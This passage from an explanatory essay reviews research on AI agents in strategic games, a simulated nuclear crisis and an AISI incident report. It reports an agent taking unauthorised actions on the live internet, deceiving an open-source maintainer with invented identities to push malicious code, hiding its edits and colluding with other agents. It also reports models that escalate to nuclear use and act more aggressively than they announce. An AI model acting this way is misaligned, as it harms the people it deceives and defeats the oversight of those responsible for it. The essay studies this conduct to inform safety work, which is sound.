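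Removing the instruction to reason step by step often softened the decline. The content of the reasoning also seems to have mattered, since models that kept cooperating wrote more about long-term consequences. Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on forward-looking reasoning from one game. With an 80-round record, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games, including the three it had not trained on. However, 98 per cent of the forward-looking reasoning they selected ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate without learning to think ahead.

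Reasoning therefore has no fixed effect on cooperation. It can help a model recognise that defecting gives a higher payoff in a single encounter, or that a contract has changed the payoffs. It can also keep a model focused on an old grievance when it would do better to forgive.

### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

In most of these games, a player can only cooperate or defect. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave models many more options. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each player announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war.

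Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats provoked escalation more often than they won compliance. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times the simulation had randomly substituted it for a less extreme choice to represent an accident.

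GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of all its open-ended games. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. In one game, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack. Its opponent, Gemini, had noticed that GPT-5.2's actions often didn't match its announcements, and expected only a conventional attack. The change resembles GPT-5.2's defection in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, since a player about to lose for good gains nothing from preserving its reputation. But Payne set deadlines only in some scenarios, so differences between their stories may account for part of the effect.

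The models were also selectively honest. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake. Once the crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

Payne's models behaved as if there were no bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting, as Fearon describes. This is partly because every game ended with a winner, either by knockout or by being ahead at the end, so a concession brought a player closer to defeat. A government can decide that losing some territory is better than a nuclear war, but a player that only wants to win has little reason to concede. Payne suggests that training may have taught models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Either is possible, but showing that models refuse concessions that would benefit them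 would require a version of the game in which both sides could share the prize.

### When a maintainer refused an agent's code

*Incident Report*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI, describes a case in which agents met resistance from real people. In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on challenges such as finding protected data in a simulated computer network. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

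AISI counted 19 actions that agents took on the live internet without its authorisation, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent cases.

That agent tried to solve the challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes and human maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer did not give in, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

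This is close to the seeker's position, because the agent needed something another party controlled, was refused and had to decide what to do next. It tried deception more than once, rather than threatening the maintainer or giving up. AISI concludes that it did so to complete its task, since nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Nobody had prohibited deception either, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents in some other runs did the same even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

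An agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. This cooperation made matters worse for the maintainer. It is a small example of the collusion that Hammond and colleagues warn about.

It is uncertain whether the agent knew it was trying to deceive real people, according to a passage of AISI's technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its deception was closer to a bluff in poker than to fraud. Its attempt to hide what it had done does not settle the question, because it might have done the same if it thought the whole thing was a game. The account also rests so far on AISI's own investigation. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American and is still working out the scope of an independent review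 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

The figures show that an agent with a harmless goal, such as finding a piece of data in a practice network, can treat a person's refusal as one more obstacle. They do not measure how often agents deceive people in ordinary use, since the public cannot get these models in the form AISI tested.

### Whether the models are pursuing goals

All this behaviour could come from agents choosing the best means to their goals, but other explanations fit parts of it equally well. One is that the models imitate human writing. Their training text includes decades of work on the prisoner's dilemma, and they often cite tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, when explaining their choices. A model could follow such a rule without working out whether it serves its goals.

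De Melo and colleagues tested this with a "harmony game", which resembles a prisoner's dilemma except that each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Three older models, including GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that defecting was safer because its partner had a competitive reputation, which would be reasonable in some other games but not in this one. The three newer models cooperated every time. They were evidently responding to the payoffs rather than just repeating a familiar strategy, although the game is easy and each model played it only once in each condition.

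Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tried another way to stop models from relying on memorised answers. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. With their payoffs, which are those of the raiding game, restraint can be worthwhile when that chance is 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it is 75 per cent. The models took the likely length of a match into account, and Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude from almost 32,000 written explanations that the models were reasoning. But textbooks teach players to cooperate less when a game is likely to end soon, so the result does not rule out imitation.

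Their tournaments also show how quickly the behaviour of a company's models can change. OpenAI's models kept cooperating in hostile surroundings, with what Payne and Alloui-Cros call catastrophic results, while Google's exploited cooperative partners. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the last round, while Google's Gemini 3 sometimes kept cooperating.

Safety training explains Claude's cooperation in last rounds better than self-interest does, since cooperating there lowered its score. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they mention fairness in their explanations even at the end of a game. He allows that they may instead be failing to reason backwards from the last round. If training has given them such a value, it does not seem to govern all their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model from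 the same developer, used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, and Mythos 5 tried to deceive a maintainer. Good behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act in very different settings.

Role-play is an obvious possible explanation for the models' behaviour in Payne's crisis games. The models were playing national leaders, one of whom was inclined to take risks, and novels and histories are full of leaders who refuse to back down. A model given the same facts but asked to advise a government might recommend a concession. But if an AI controls something real, it does as much damage when playing an aggressive character as when it is aggressive itself.

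Models may also recognise that they are in a test. This could make them behave better if they expect the testers to correct bad behaviour, or worse if they think nobody can get hurt. The prisoner's dilemma is so well known that a capable model will almost certainly recognise it as an experiment. The models' explanations cannot establish whether this changed their behaviour because, as de Melo and colleagues warn, a model may produce a plausible reason after the fact.

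The best evidence that current models are instrumentally rational comes from experiments in which changing one condition changes the model's choice. When a contract makes cooperating more rewarding than defecting, models that had defected cooperate, which is hard to explain by a fixed habit or a general tendency to be nice. The long games are evidence against instrumental rationality, because the models kept up conflicts that were losing them points. Current models seem to be instrumentally rational only in some settings, mostly where the payoffs are explicit and the game is short.

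In every case, people supplied the goal, whether it was to score points, win a crisis or find a piece of data, so the results concern how models choose the means to a given goal. Under Thorstad's distinctions, they lend some support to the claim that agents will find deception or force useful, but provide almost no evidence about whether an AI would seek power over humanity.

### Superintelligence developed without other agents

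Better reasoning might eventually remove the models' lapses, but Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that it will not make the models better partners if developers keep to their present methods. They call these methods "solipsistic" because developers train a system on a fixed body of data and score it on fixed tests, as if nobody would react to what it does. A solipsistic superintelligence, in their sense, is an extremely capable problem-solver developed this way.

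Their argument starts from the standard mathematical picture of an agent learning to act. In a given state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities do not depend on the agent's policy π, its general way of choosing actions. Once the agent is at work among people, companies and other AI systems, they notice its policy and change their own behaviour, so that

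P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a).

Suppose the seeker learns from old records that it can buy computing time more cheaply by inventing a rival supplier. In the records, the bluff works 80 per cent of the time. It saves 20 when it works and costs 10 when it fails, so it is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 on average. The seeker starts bluffing in every negotiation, and the sellers catch on. If the bluff now works only 10 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10 = −7. Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation "self-undermining", because the more an agent exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the more reason those people have to change how they behave.

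The paper also uses "cooperation" in an unusual sense, to mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. This process can include competition. In the paper's example, rival AI systems make false restaurant bookings to secure seats for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Each system does its job well, yet tables stand empty while hundreds of people go without dinner. The paper therefore claims that a solipsistic superintelligence, even if it were not hostile, could do exactly what its users wanted and still help to push everyone into a worse arrangement.

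One objection is that a superintelligence could learn to predict how others will adapt. Trivedi and colleagues answer that its arrival would create situations for which no past data exist, that people would respond to the predictions themselves, and that there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. These limits are real, but they apply to any agent, including one trained among others. An AI also doesn't need perfect foresight if it can learn quickly from its mistakes. The seeker, for example, could drop its bluff after a few failures and try another. AI systems can adapt in days while institutions take months or years, as Trivedi and colleagues point out, so people might be the ones who fall behind.

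Trivedi and colleagues add that even perfect prediction would not make it legitimate for an AI to impose outcomes on people who had no chance to contest them. They treat legitimacy as a limit on which solutions are acceptable. That is a good reason for people not to build or accept such a system, but it restrains the system itself only if the system values legitimacy, or if people who reject an arrangement can make it fail by withdrawing.

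Others expect competition to solve the problem, since users would abandon AI systems that treated them badly. Trivedi and colleagues reply that competition favours cooperation only when the same parties keep meeting, can identify each other and can punish cheats. AI agents may be anonymous, and developers can retrain them overnight. The *CoopEval* results support this reply, because repeated interaction did much less to promote cooperation when partners changed. The results also support Trivedi and colleagues' proposal to design institutions along with AI systems, because contracts and mediators worked where repetition failed.

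The evidence gives less support to the idea that training on fixed data leaves a system unable to cooperate. De Melo and colleagues did not train their models to reciprocate, yet the models rewarded generous partners and resisted extortionists. Human text records people adapting to each other, so a system can learn a good deal about other agents without meeting any during training. Because the partners were scripted, the results don't show how the models would fare against opponents that studied them in return. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test AI systems with partners that adapt. For example, a partner that knew GPT-5.2 tends to defect in the last round could protect itself by defecting then too.

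The self-undermining argument also depends on other agents being able to respond. Sellers who see through the seeker's bluff can refuse to deal with the seeker, and a maintainer who suspects a fake identity can reject its code. If the seeker could take the computing time and leave the holder unable to react, no such response would undermine its plan.
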